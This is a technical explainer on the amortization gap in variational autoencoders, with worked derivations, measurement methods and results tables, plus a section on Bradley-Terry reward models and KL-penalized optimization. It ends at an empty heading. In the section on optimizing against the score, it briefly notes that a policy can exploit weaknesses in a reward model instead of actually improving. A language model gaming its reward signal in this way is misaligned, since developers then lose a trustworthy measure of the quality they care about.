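# The amortization gap in inference networks and learned reward models

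## What does it mean to amortize inference or evaluation?

Amortized inference is a machine-learning technique that trains one function to answer many similar statistical questions. In accounting, to amortize a cost is to spread it over many periods or uses. Amortized inference spreads computation in a similar way. Most of it happens once, during training, and each later question then takes a single pass through a neural network. The answers are usually somewhat worse than those from a separate calculation for each question, and this loss is called the amortization gap.

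Reward models, which developers use to train chatbots and other language models, are built similarly. People compare a limited number of responses. A network learns from their choices and can then score any response in one pass, without a person looking at it.

### Latent-variable models and the posterior

A latent-variable model treats each observation as the product of something hidden. Write x for the observation, say an image of a handwritten digit, and z for the hidden or latent variable, which might encode the digit's identity and slant. The model consists of a prior p(z), the probability of each hidden value before any data arrive, and a likelihood p(x | z), the probability of the observation given the hidden value. Inference goes from x back to z. Its full answer is the posterior, the distribution over hidden values once x is known, which Bayes' rule supplies:

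p(z | x) = p(z) p(x | z) / p(x)

The numerator is easy to compute, but the marginal likelihood p(x) can be hard because it sums p(z) p(x | z) over every possible z. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (Kim, Wiseman and Rush, 2018) uses models of sentences to show when that sum is feasible. If z is one of K cluster labels, a program can enumerate the labels, although if a recurrent neural network generates the words, it has to run K such networks over the sentence. If z is a vector of real numbers, the sum becomes an integral, and a neural network inside the integral generally rules out an exact solution. Approximating the integral on a grid is also impractical, since a grid with 10 points along each of 20 dimensions has 10^20 points, and each needs a pass through the network.

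### Variational inference for one observation

Variational inference gives up the exact posterior and looks for a good approximation. The analyst first chooses a variational family, the set of distributions from which the approximation will come. A common choice is Gaussians with independent coordinates, so that for a z with d dimensions the search is over d means and d standard deviations. The analyst then looks for the member q that is closest to the posterior, where closeness means a small Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

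KL(q(z) ‖ p(z | x)) = E_q[log q(z) − log p(z | x)]

Here E_q is an average over values of z drawn from q. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise, and it is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is not symmetric. Because the average is over q, the divergence penalizes q heavily for putting probability on values that the posterior nearly excludes, but only lightly for missing a region that the posterior includes.

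The formula contains the posterior, the very thing nobody can compute. Kingma and Welling (2019), in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, get round this by starting from log p(x). They replace p(x) with p(x, z) / p(z | x), multiply and divide by q, and average over q. The result holds for any q:

log p(x) = E_q[log p(x, z) − log q(z)] + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z | x))

The first term on the right is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. It involves only the joint probability p(x, z) and q, so a program can estimate it from samples. Since the KL divergence is never negative, the ELBO never exceeds log p(x). And since log p(x) does not depend on q, any change to q that raises the ELBO lowers the divergence by the same amount, so we can minimize the divergence even though we cannot compute it. The ELBO also equals E_q[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)), which is high when the hidden values drawn from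 q explain the observation well and q stays near the prior.

For a single x, a program starts from some means and standard deviations. It then draws values of z, estimates the slope of the ELBO, and adjusts the means and standard deviations to increase it, repeating these steps until the ELBO stops rising. If the search succeeds, it ends at the per-instance optimum, the best member of the family for that observation. None of this work carries over to the next observation, which, as *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) points out, poses a new optimization problem.

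### One encoder for all observations

The variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced, does away with the loop. An encoder, or inference network, with weights φ takes x as input and outputs the means and standard deviations of q directly. A second network, the decoder, with weights θ, defines the likelihood p(x | z). Training adjusts both sets of weights to raise one total over the N observations in the dataset:

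ELBO(θ, φ; x₁) + ELBO(θ, φ; x₂) + … + ELBO(θ, φ; x_N)

Each training step uses a random batch of observations, 100 in the 2013 experiments. For each observation x, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the program draws Gaussian noise ε and sets z = μ + σε. This "reparameterization trick" makes z a differentiable function of μ and σ, so ordinary gradient methods can train the encoder through the sampling step. The decoder then computes the probability of x given z, and one update changes φ and θ together. Kingma and Welling found that one noise draw per observation was enough at that batch size.

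Separate variational inference on N observations optimizes N sets of means and standard deviations, each fitted to its own observation. Amortized inference optimizes only the encoder's parameters φ, so a change that improves the approximation for one observation also alters it for the others. *Dynamical Variational Autoencoders* (2020), a review, describes this as a stronger assumption about the variational family, which is expected to increase the divergence from the exact posterior.

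Whether amortization saves computation depends on the number of observations. In an invented but plausible example, separate optimization needs 500 gradient steps per observation, and training the encoder takes as much computation as a million such steps. The encoder then has to process about 2,000 new observations to save as much computation as its training used, and each further observation takes little more than a forward pass. For ten observations, separate optimization would take far less computation. Amortization also saves computation during training. Every update to the decoder shifts the posterior of every observation, so separate optimizations would have to be repeated throughout training. *Advances in Variational Inference* (2017) describes them as particularly computationally demanding in this situation.

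In the 2013 experiments, the encoder-based method could run efficiently on the whole of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, but Monte Carlo expectation maximization, one of the rival methods, could not. It had no encoder, so it sampled hidden values for the observations with ten steps of a gradient-guided sampler before each round of five weight updates. The networks were small, and because this comparison was with per-case sampling, it does not measure how much accuracy an encoder loses relative to per-case optimization within the same family.

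### Where the word comes from

Kingma and Welling trace amortized inference back to the Helmholtz machine of 1995, perhaps the first model with a network trained to infer hidden causes. The phrase "amortized inference" appears later, in *Learning Stochastic Inverses* by Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman (2013). They wanted to explain how people recognize a scene in a few hundred milliseconds when Bayesian inference on a computer tends to take many iterations. They suggested that people and robots face many similar inference problems and can shift part of the work into shared precomputation. Their algorithm learned from samples how to run a model backwards, from observations to causes. The learned answers served as proposals, which a conventional sampler then accepted or rejected.

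Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, brought the term into cognitive science. They contrasted amortized inference with "memoryless" algorithms, which need as much computation to answer the same question twice as to answer two different ones. In their first experiment, 146 people judged whether officers in a military hierarchy had defected, given the behavior of other officers. Half answered a simple question before a complex one that contained it, and the other half answered them in the reverse order. Gershman and Goodman used Bayes' rule to predict each person's complex answer from their simple one. The predictions correlated with the actual answers when the simple question came first (r = 0.28), but not significantly when it came second (r = −0.11). The effect is modest, but it is consistent with a drawback of any amortized method, which is that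 an error in a stored answer carries over into later answers that use it.

These people seem to have reused a particular earlier answer. A VAE encoder stores weights rather than answers, and it produces outputs even for inputs that were not in its training data. The 2013 VAE paper did not use the word "amortized", but by 2019 Kingma and Welling were applying it to their encoder and citing Gershman and Goodman for it. *A Tutorial on Parametric Variational Inference* (2023) credits the method itself to Rezende, Mohamed and Wierstra, who independently developed much the same construction and published it in 2014.

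### Reward models

Developers have no formula for what makes a language model's response good, so they ask people. Asking about every response during training would be far too slow, so they collect a limited set of judgments and train a network on them.

The usual judgment is a preference pair, which consists of two responses to the same prompt and a mark for the one the annotator liked better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey of the statistics of this approach, gives an example in which the prompt asks who the South African president is. One response names Jacob Zuma. The annotator preferred the other, which names Cyril Ramaphosa as of the model's last update and advises checking a current source.

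To turn such choices into scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. As Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, sets it out, every item has a hidden positive strength, and the chance that a judge prefers a to b is a's strength divided by the sum of the two. With each strength written as the exponential of a score r, the formula becomes

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

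Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of two gives 0.88. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so a score of 3 has no meaning by itself. Adding a constant to every score changes no prediction, and the constant could even vary from prompt to prompt, because annotators compare responses to the same prompt.

The reward model is typically a pretrained language model with its output layer replaced by a small one that returns a single number. Its training loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the annotator's actual choice:

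loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is 0.69 when the two responses have equal scores. It falls to 0.13 when the chosen response leads by two points and rises to 2.13 when it trails by two, so pairs scored in the wrong order affect the weights most. Training minimizes the average loss over all pairs, and Lambert reports that developers usually train on the data only once, to avoid overfitting.

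The formula also reduces disagreement to one number. If 70% of annotators prefer a to b, the best-fitting lead is 0.85 points, whether every annotator wavers or two camps hold firm, opposite views. Liu and colleagues stress that real feedback is noisy, subjective and uneven across annotators, so this averaging matters in practice.

### Optimizing against the score

Developers use the reward model to push another model, the policy π, toward higher scores. π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives response y to prompt x. The score is a proxy reward, a stand-in for the quality that people care about.

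One common method is reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, often proximal policy optimization (PPO), raises the probability of responses that scored well. The objective, averaged over prompts, is

E_π[r(x, y)] − τ KL(π(y | x) ‖ π_ref(y | x))

The reference policy π_ref is typically the model before this stage of training, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. Liu and colleagues explain that without the penalty, the policy may drift far from the reference and exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of actually improving. For a fixed reward model, the objective has an exact solution, which gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/τ). If one response scores two points higher than another, this multiplies its odds over the other by about 7 when τ = 1 and by about 55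 when τ = 0.5. In practice, PPO only approximates this solution.

Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the reference policy, scores them all, and returns the one with the highest score. It doesn't change the policy's weights, so it needs no training run, but it has to generate n responses for every prompt.

Best-of-n has no explicit penalty, but its KL divergence from the reference policy is easy to calculate. Let u be the share of the reference policy's responses that score below a given response. If ties are rare, selection multiplies that response's probability by n·u^(n−1). Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected responses gives a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. KL divergence can therefore be used to measure how far either method has moved the outputs.

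### Fitted on average, used one case at a time

The encoder and the reward model are each a single function whose weights are shared across all cases, and each is trained on an objective summed over a dataset: ELBOs over observations for the encoder, log-probabilities over preference pairs for the reward model. Whether a reward model should be called "amortized" depends largely on what a separate evaluation of one response would consist of, which is less clear than what a separate optimization for one observation would be.

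An amortized model can have a low average error and still be badly wrong on individual inputs. Suppose an encoder falls 5 nats short of the per-instance optimum on one observation in a thousand and matches it on the rest. The average shortfall is 0.005 nats, so fixing the bad case would barely improve the training objective. Anyone who needs the posterior for that observation still gets the full 5-nat error. A reward model can likewise misjudge a rare kind of response with almost no effect on its average loss, and the single number it outputs doesn't indicate that the response is rare.

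## How is the amortization gap defined and measured?

The KL divergence between the ELBO and log p(x) combines two sources of error. The variational family may not contain a close approximation to the true posterior, and the encoder may not output a good approximation even when the family contains one. *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (Cremer, Li and Duvenaud, 2018) showed how to separate these errors, and the split is still in use. For example, *Instance-Adaptive Parametrization for Amortized Variational Inference* (Pollastro, Apicella and colleagues, 2026) relies on it to identify which error its new encoder targets.

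### The decomposition

Take a trained model and one observation x. Let q be the distribution that the encoder outputs for x, let q* be the per-instance optimum, and write L[q] and L[q*] for their ELBOs. The total loss, or inference gap, is log p(x) − L[q]. Subtracting and adding L[q*] gives

log p(x) − L[q] = (log p(x) − L[q*]) + (L[q*] − L[q])

The first bracket is the approximation gap and the second is the amortization gap.

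The identity log p(x) = L[q] + KL(q ‖ p(z | x)) holds for q* as well as for q, so the approximation gap becomes

log p(x) − L[q*] = KL(q* ‖ p(z | x))

For the amortization gap, apply the identity to each term:

L[q*] − L[q] = [log p(x) − KL(q* ‖ p(z | x))] − [log p(x) − KL(q ‖ p(z | x))]

= KL(q ‖ p(z | x)) − KL(q* ‖ p(z | x))

Here log p(x) cancels, so an analyst can measure the amortization gap without knowing it.

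The approximation gap cannot be negative because it is a KL divergence. The amortization gap cannot be negative because the encoder's output belongs to the variational family, and q* has the highest ELBO of any member. The measured amortization gap can still be negative if the search for q* ends at a poor local optimum, because the encoder's output may then have a higher ELBO than the search result.

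Suppose the posterior over two hidden values is Gaussian with means of 0, variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, while the family contains only Gaussians with independent coordinates. The best member of the family has the right means and a variance of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 in each coordinate, which leaves an approximation gap of −½ log 0.36 = 0.51 nats. If the encoder outputs those variances but misses one mean by 0.3, the amortization gap is ½ · 0.3² / 0.36 = 0.125 nats. If we then widen the family to include correlated Gaussians, the encoder's output and the total loss of 0.64 nats stay the same, but the per-instance optimum is now the posterior itself, so the whole loss counts as amortization gap. We therefore need to know the family to interpret an amortization gap.

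The gap is also defined relative to a particular model. The trained decoder determines the posterior p(z | x), so an encoder with no gap would still inherit any errors in how the decoder models the data.

Some of the loss may come from incomplete training of the encoder. Rohleff and Schropp (2026), who use VAEs to model how individual patients respond to drugs, count this part separately in *From the ELBO to Maximum Likelihood*. They define the amortization gap as the difference between the total ELBO at the per-instance optima and the best total ELBO that any setting of the encoder's weights can reach. The difference between that best total and the actual encoder's total is an "optimization gap". The amortization gap that Cremer and colleagues measure is the sum of the two. Rohleff and Schropp's narrower definition makes most sense for a whole dataset, because a network can nearly always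 output the right means and variances for one observation if the others don't matter. It is also hard to use in practice, since finding the best possible weights would require perfect training.

### An example with two noise levels

We can calculate the gap exactly in simple models. Suppose a hidden quantity z has the distribution N(0, 1), and an instrument returns y = z + noise. The noise has variance 1/3 or 3, with equal probability. Someone who analyzes each reading separately knows which noise level applied, but the encoder receives only y.

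For noise variance s, Bayes' rule gives a Gaussian posterior with mean y/(1 + s) and variance s/(1 + s). With s = 1/3 the posterior is N(0.75y, 0.25), and with s = 3 it is N(0.25y, 0.75). The second number in each bracket is the variance. If the variational family is the set of all Gaussians, it contains both posteriors, so the approximation gap is zero and the amortization gap is simply the KL divergence from the encoder's output to the posterior. Young (2026), in *Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes*, uses the same simplification. For two Gaussians the divergence is

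KL(N(m, v) ‖ N(μ, σ²)) = ½ [v/σ² − 1 + (m − μ)²/σ² + log(σ²/v)]

Consider encoders that output N(ay, v), where a and v are constants. To average over readings we need the mean of y², which is 1 + s, or 4/3 at low noise and 4 at high noise. The average gaps are then

low noise: ½ [4v − 1 + (16/3)(a − 0.75)² + log(0.25/v)]

high noise: ½ [(4/3)v − 1 + (16/3)(a − 0.25)² + log(0.75/v)]

The two squared terms have equal weight, so the best a is halfway between 0.75 and 0.25, at 0.5. The terms in v average to ½ [(8/3)v − log v], whose slope is zero at v = 3/8 = 0.375. The best encoder of this form therefore outputs N(0.5y, 0.375). Its average gaps are

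low noise: ½ [1.5 − 1 + 0.333 − 0.405] = 0.214

high noise: ½ [0.5 − 1 + 0.333 + 0.693] = 0.263

which average to about 0.24 nats.

On a single reading the gap can be far larger. Take y = 10 at low noise. The posterior is N(7.5, 0.25) and the encoder outputs N(5, 0.375), so the gap is

½ [1.5 − 1 + 2.5²/0.25 − 0.405] = ½ [0.5 + 25 − 0.405] ≈ 12.5 nats

Nearly all of this comes from the mean, which is off by five posterior standard deviations. This case barely affects the average, because at low noise a reading of 10 lies 8.7 standard deviations from zero and would almost never occur in training.

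An encoder that could vary a and v with y would do better on average but much worse on this reading. When y is 10, high noise is about 40 billion times as likely as low noise, so the encoder would output almost exactly the high-noise posterior, N(2.5, 0.75). If the noise had been low, its gap would be about 50 nats.

If the encoder isn't given the noise level, more training or more layers cannot bring the average gap to zero. In *Mind the Gap when Conditioning Amortised Inference in Sequential Latent-Variable Models*, Bayer, Soelch and colleagues (2021) examined this problem in time-series models, where the posterior often depends on later observations the encoder never receives. They call the gap caused by these missing inputs a "conditioning gap" and treat it as separate from the amortization gap, although a gap measured against the per-instance optimum includes it.

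They also showed that if its family is flexible enough, such an encoder trained with the ELBO learns a normalized geometric mean of the possible posteriors, whereas Bayes' rule without the missing input would give a mixture of them. The geometric mean is small wherever any one of the posteriors is small, which can make the encoder overconfident. In the example, the two noise levels are equally likely when y is about 1.48. The mixture then has a variance of 0.64, while the geometric mean has a variance of 0.375.

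An encoder can also lose information it needs when it compresses its input. The neural processes that Young analyzes average the features of n data points before computing a posterior. The exact posterior variance depends on the squares of those features, which the average does not preserve. When the data outweigh the prior in the simplest one-dimensional case, the gap from the variance alone approaches 1/(8n) nats, or about 0.001 nats for 100 points.

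### Measuring the gap in a trained VAE

A trained VAE usually has no closed-form posterior. Pollastro and colleagues avoid this problem in part of their work by using synthetic data with a known posterior. For image models, Cremer and colleagues had to estimate L[q], L[q*] and log p(x) separately for each image.

L[q] is the easiest. The encoder processes the image once, and the program estimates the ELBO from 5,000 draws of z.

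To estimate L[q*], they ignored the encoder's output and ran ordinary variational inference on each image. For the family of Gaussians with independent coordinates, each search started from the mean and variance of the prior, N(0, I), and adjusted them with Adam, a standard gradient-based optimizer. Each step used 100 draws of z to estimate the ELBO. Every 100 steps, the program compared the average of the last 100 ELBO values with the best average so far, and it stopped after ten checks in a row without improvement. Starting from the encoder's output would probably have been faster, but it would have made the baseline depend on the encoder being tested. The searches took a lot of computation, so the evaluation covered 1,000 images each from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, and only 100 from a simplified version of CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs.

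For log p(x) they computed two lower bounds. The first is the importance-weighted bound, often called the IWAE bound after the importance weighted autoencoder:

E[log((1/k) Σᵢ p(x, zᵢ)/q(zᵢ))], with k independent draws zᵢ from q

The ratio p(x, z)/q(z) averages to exactly p(x), but the logarithm of a noisy estimate is too low on average. Suppose the ratio is half of p(x) or one and a half times p(x), with equal probability. With k = 1, the bound is the ELBO, and it falls 0.14 nats short of log p(x). With k = 2, averaging inside the logarithm reduces the shortfall to 0.07 nats. The bound approaches log p(x) as k grows, and Cremer and colleagues used k = 5,000. According to their slides about the work, the draws come from the optimized q*.

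The importance-weighted bound can still be poor if q rarely produces the values of z that matter. Annealed importance sampling (AIS) reaches those values gradually. It uses a series of distributions proportional to p(z) p(x | z)^β, where β rises from 0, which gives the prior, to 1, which gives the posterior. One chain works as follows:

1. Draw z from the prior and set a weight w to 1.
2. Raise β slightly, and multiply w by p(x | z) raised to the power of that increase.
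3. Move z with a sampling step that leaves the new intermediate distribution unchanged.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until β reaches 1.

The final weight also averages to p(x), so the program estimates log p(x) by averaging the weights of many chains and taking the logarithm. Wu, Burda and colleagues (2016) explain in *On the Quantitative Analysis of Decoder-Based Generative Models* that this estimate is too low on average, and that the probability of it exceeding log p(x) by more than b nats is below e^(−b). For an overshoot of more than 5 nats, the probability is below 0.7%.

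Cremer and colleagues ran 100 chains for each image, with 10,000 intermediate distributions per chain. Each move used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampler that follows the gradient of the log-probability, with ten small "leapfrog" steps, or ten million steps per image in total. Every chain started from the prior, so the estimate did not depend on the encoder. Both bounds tend to be too low, so they used the larger one as their estimate of log p(x).

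### Checking the estimate of log p(x)

A lower bound alone doesn't show how far it is below the true value. *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo* (Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams, 2015) gives a way to compute an upper bound as well. Running AIS backwards, from the posterior to the prior, gives an unbiased estimate of 1/p(x). The logarithm of this estimate tends to fall below −log p(x), so negating it gives an upper bound on log p(x).

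The backward run has to start from an exact posterior sample, which is normally as hard to obtain as log p(x) itself. With simulated data it is easy, because when z is drawn from the prior and x is then drawn from the decoder given z, that z is an exact sample from the posterior for x. If the forward and backward runs give nearly equal estimates, log p(x) must be close to both.

Cremer and colleagues found that the two bounds agreed within 0.1 nat on 1,000 simulated images for each of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They agreed within 1 nat on 100 simulated images for 3-bit CIFAR, a version of the CIFAR-10 color photographs with each color channel of each pixel reduced to one bit. The check would have taken unreasonably long on the original CIFAR-10. A difference of 1 nat is small compared with the amortization gaps they measured on 3-bit CIFAR, but not compared with the smallest approximation gap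 there, 1.6 nats.

The check also depends on simulated images resembling real ones closely enough for AIS to be about as accurate on both. Grosse and colleagues say there is no rigorous guarantee of this for real data.

Without AIS, the error can be very large. Wu and colleagues tested a VAE with 50 latent dimensions on MNIST images with continuous pixel values. On test images, AIS gave an average log-likelihood of 991 nats, while an importance-weighted bound with 200,000 draws gave only 826 in similar computing time. Since both are lower bounds, the importance-weighted bound was at least about 165 nats too low. On training images with continuous pixel values, the shortfall was at least 33 nats. Wu and colleagues interpreted the larger shortfall on test images as a sign that the encoder, which supplied the draws, had overfitted. For MNIST images with only black and white pixels, they put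 the shortfall at 1 nat or more.

### Which way the errors push

The decomposition has two main sources of error. If the search for q* stops too early, the estimate of L[q*] is too low, so the amortization gap looks smaller than it is and the approximation gap looks larger by the same amount. If the estimate of log p(x) is too low, the approximation gap looks too small, but the amortization gap does not change. The table gives invented values, in nats.

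| | log p(x) | L[q*] | L[q] | Approximation gap | Amortization gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact values | −90.0 | −91.5 | −93.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Search for q* stops early | −90.0 | −91.8 | −93.0 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Estimate of log p(x) too low | −90.4 | −91.5 | −93.0 | 1.1 | 1.5 |

Apart from sampling noise, a measured amortization gap is a lower bound on the real one. Stopping the optimization early makes amortization look less important relative to approximation, while a loose estimate of log p(x) makes it look more important. Anyone who claims that amortization causes most of the loss therefore needs the bidirectional check, even though the amortization gap itself doesn't depend on log p(x).

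Pollastro and colleagues compare the ELBOs of two models on held-out data from image benchmarks. This takes much less compute because it requires neither a per-image search nor AIS. The difference in ELBO equals the change in the amortization gap if both models share the same decoder and variational family. If training has also changed the decoder, a higher ELBO may instead come from a higher log p(x), or from a posterior that the family can match more closely.

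## How large is the gap in trained networks, and what drives it?

The reference measurements come from Cremer and colleagues, who in 2018 estimated both gaps on training images from three datasets. For each dataset they trained one VAE whose family was Gaussians with independent coordinates, and another whose family was a richer "auxiliary flow". A flow passes a draw from a Gaussian through a series of invertible neural-network transformations, so the resulting distribution can be curved or have several peaks. The auxiliary version adds random variables for more flexibility. The table gives the results in nats, and its last column is the amortization gap divided by the total loss.

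| Dataset (images evaluated) | Family | Approximation gap | Amortization gap | Amortization share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (1,000) | Independent Gaussians | 1.43 | 1.34 | 48% |
| MNIST (1,000) | Auxiliary flow | 1.44 | 1.41 | 49% |
| Fashion-MNIST (1,000) | Independent Gaussians | 3.06 | 4.22 | 58% |
| Fashion-MNIST (1,000) | Auxiliary flow | 1.69 | 4.66 | 73% |
| 3-bit CIFAR (100) | Independent Gaussians | 14.75 | 37.47 | 72% |
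| 3-bit CIFAR (100) | Auxiliary flow | 1.60 | 42.12 | 96% |

On MNIST the two gaps were about equal. On the harder datasets amortization accounted for most of the loss, and for nearly all of it with the flow on 3-bit CIFAR. Image size explains little of this difference. Fashion-MNIST images have as many pixels as MNIST digits, but with independent Gaussians their amortization gap was three times as large. A 3-bit CIFAR image has about four times as many binary values as a digit (3,072 against 784), but its gap was 28 times as large.

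These results are old, and the networks were small. The encoders for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST had two hidden layers of 200 units each, and the CIFAR encoder had three convolutional layers. The CIFAR figures are based on only 100 images. Cremer and colleagues concluded only that amortization was probably the main cause of poor inference for the datasets and architectures they tested. Image models today are far larger, and the split between the two gaps could differ in them.

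### Encoder capacity

A small encoder may be unable to output the right means and standard deviations for many different images. Cremer and colleagues trained a VAE with two latent dimensions so that they could plot its distributions. For one image, the encoder's Gaussian barely overlapped the true posterior. They attributed this to the encoder's limited capacity.

To test this explanation, they widened the encoder's hidden layers from 200 to 500 units and retrained the models. With independent Gaussians, the amortization gap fell from 4.22 to 3.09 nats on Fashion-MNIST and from 1.34 to 1.11 on MNIST. With the auxiliary flow, it fell from 4.66 to 3.76 on Fashion-MNIST and from 1.41 to 0.75 on MNIST.

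The decoder could change in this experiment too, which makes the result harder to interpret. On Fashion-MNIST with independent Gaussians, the approximation gap rose from 3.06 to 3.65 nats, so the total loss fell by only about half a nat. The ELBO improved by 2.0 nats, about 1.5 of which came from a higher log p(x). Most of the benefit of the larger encoder therefore came from a better model of the images.

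The number of training images also affects the gap. When Cremer and colleagues trained on only 1,000 MNIST digits, the ELBO for those digits was just below log p(x), even with independent Gaussians. A network of fixed size can fit a few cases more closely than many, although this model was overfitting.

### A richer family also adds capacity

In another experiment, Cremer and colleagues trained a VAE on MNIST, discarded its encoder, and trained new encoders for the same fixed decoder, so the posteriors were identical in every comparison. The new encoders had no hidden layers, which made them very weak and the amortization gap large.

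| Family, with a linear encoder | Approximation gap | Amortization gap |
|---|---|---|
| Independent Gaussians | 1.91 | 43.22 |
| Auxiliary flow | 0.78 | 13.10 |
| Flow | 0.43 | 12.86 |

The flow reduced the total loss by 31.8 nats, of which 30.4 came from a smaller amortization gap and only 1.5 from a smaller approximation gap. People usually choose a richer family to reduce the approximation gap.

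The way a flow works explains this. It splits z into two halves, z₁ and z₂, and replaces z₁ with

z₁ · σ₁(z₂) + μ₁(z₂)

It then changes z₂ in the same way, using functions of the new z₁. Each of these functions is a small neural network whose weights are the same for every image. A linear encoder outputs a simple Gaussian whose mean is a linear function of the pixels, and the flow then transforms it so that the final mean is a nonlinear function of the pixels. The flow therefore partly substitutes for the hidden layers of a larger encoder. Cremer and colleagues warn that other researchers may have credited a more expressive family with improvements that came from reducing the amortization error.

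In the main experiments, by contrast, the amortization gap was slightly larger with the auxiliary flow than with independent Gaussians. Those encoders already had hidden layers, so the flow had less capacity to add. The per-instance search also refitted the flow's networks to each image, which gave the encoder a closer fit to match. The decoders were different too, and their posteriors were much harder to approximate.

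### How the decoder adapts to the family

VAE training adjusts both the encoder and the decoder to raise the ELBO. Even if the decoder models the images no better, it can raise the ELBO by producing posteriors that the variational family can match, which lowers the KL divergence.

The approximation gap in a Gaussian VAE is small partly because training makes the posteriors nearly Gaussian. Cremer and colleagues checked for this by searching for the best independent Gaussian for each posterior, both in models trained with Gaussians and in models trained with the auxiliary flow. On MNIST, the best Gaussian fell 1.4 nats short of log p(x) in the model trained with Gaussians and 24.6 nats short in the model trained with the flow. The shortfalls were 3.1 and 35.1 nats on Fashion-MNIST, and 14.8 and 41.1 on 3-bit CIFAR.

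A decoder with more capacity can do this more easily. On MNIST, the approximation gap was 3.90 nats for a decoder with no hidden layers, 1.83 with two, and 1.63 with four. This helps explain why amortization accounts for so much of the loss in the first table, since training had already reduced the approximation gap.

The training schedule affects the posteriors too. The main models used a warm-up, in which the weight on the −log q term of the ELBO rises from 0 to 1 early in training. Without the warm-up, an independent Gaussian could match the posteriors of the MNIST model trained with the flow to within 2.7 nats, compared with 24.6 nats with the warm-up.

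On Fashion-MNIST with independent Gaussians, leaving out the warm-up also reduced the amortization gap from 4.22 to 3.05 nats and the total loss from 7.28 to 4.34. But the estimate of log p(x) fell by 5.1 nats and the ELBO by 2.2, so the model trained without warm-up was worse despite its smaller gap.

### When the encoder lacks part of the data

Bayer and colleagues trace the conditioning gap to inputs that the encoder never receives, so the gap does not depend on the encoder's size. Developers of sequence models often leave out later observations, either to save computation or because those observations don't exist yet, as when a robot has to act immediately.

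In one experiment, they fed MNIST digits to a model one row at a time, from top to bottom. The first few rows of a 3, an 8, a 9 and a 0 can look alike. The later rows distinguish the digits and so change the posterior for the earlier steps, but an encoder that doesn't see those rows has to output the same approximate posterior for all four.

More capacity cannot remove this gap, as in the example with two noise levels. A richer family does not help either, because Bayer and colleagues derived the best shared answer without restricting the family. They define the gap as the average KL divergence from that answer to the true posteriors. It is defined only as an average over data, whereas the amortization gap also has a value for each observation.

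The gap disappears if the missing observations carry no further information about the hidden state. This happens when the current observation already reveals the state, or when the state evolves deterministically. Several earlier studies found almost no benefit from giving the encoder the full sequence. Bayer and colleagues suspect that the datasets in those studies contained too many such cases, and they point to popular reinforcement-learning simulators, whose dynamics are deterministic.

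On the row-by-row digits, the ELBO was −98.99 nats when the encoder received only the rows so far and −88.45 when it received all of them. On drone flight paths, the full encoder had a higher ELBO on test data (2.41) than an encoder that received the past plus a short look at the start of the sequence (2.13). On traffic speeds from a motorway near Seattle, the two were about equal on test data, at −2.78 for the full encoder and −2.75 for the other, while an encoder without the initial look reached −2.97.

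Each ELBO came from a separately trained model, so the differences reflect both better inference and changes in the decoder. Bayer and colleagues proved that when the encoder lacks relevant data, the decoder that maximizes the ELBO is generally not the one that maximizes the likelihood. They generated 10,000 images from each digit model, which requires no encoder, and used a classifier to count how often each digit appeared. The KL divergence of these counts from a uniform distribution was 0.098 for the model whose encoder lacked the later rows, 0.015 for the other model, and 0.002 for real digits.

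### One network for many models

A VAE's encoder serves one model. Psychologists who study decision-making usually fit many variants of a model to their data, and each variant normally requires a new inference network. In *CogFormer*, Huang, Schumacher and colleagues (2026) trained networks that each cover many variants and measured the resulting loss of accuracy.

Their models treat a decision as noisy evidence that accumulates until it reaches a threshold. The network takes a set of responses and response times and infers parameters such as the accumulation rate and the threshold height. It learns from simulated data, for which the researchers know the right parameters. It also receives a description of the decision model, including which parameters are free and which experimental conditions affect them.

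Huang and colleagues tested five designs in each of three families of models: the diffusion decision model for choices between two options, the racing diffusion model for choices among several, and the circular diffusion model for continuous responses such as directions. They compared using a separate network for each design, one for each family, and one for all three families. The table gives the median error in the recovered parameters, normalized to have no units.

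| Model family | One network per design | One per family | One for all families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion decision | 0.078 | 0.087 | 0.091 |
| Racing diffusion | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.117 |
| Circular diffusion | 0.075 | 0.083 | 0.087 |

Using one network for everything raised the error by 4% to 17%. It also made the posteriors somewhat wider, with posterior contraction, which measures how much the data narrow the prior, falling by 4 to 5 percentage points.

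Measuring the error in each parameter separately can miss errors in how the parameters vary together. To check for these, Huang and colleagues trained classifiers to tell samples from the family networks apart from samples from the single-design networks. The classifiers scored between 0.67 and 0.70, where 0.5 is chance, so the joint posteriors were detectably different. This test used only ten datasets per design.

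The comparison measures the accuracy lost by widening a network's scope, not the amortization gap, because the single-design networks are amortized too. Fitting each dataset separately might be more accurate than any of the networks. The last column of the table is also harder to interpret because the amount of training per family differs. The five single-design networks for one family used 32 million simulations in total, as did each family network. The network for all three families also used 32 million, so it had about a third as many per family.

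More training helped, with classifier scores moving closer to 0.5 as the number of simulations grew, though scores were generally worse for designs with more parameters. Larger networks helped only up to a point. In shorter training runs, the average error was 0.179 with two attention layers, 0.124 with eight and 0.127 with sixteen. Enlarging an encoder without also training it more may therefore stop shrinking the gap.

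### Sparse autoencoders

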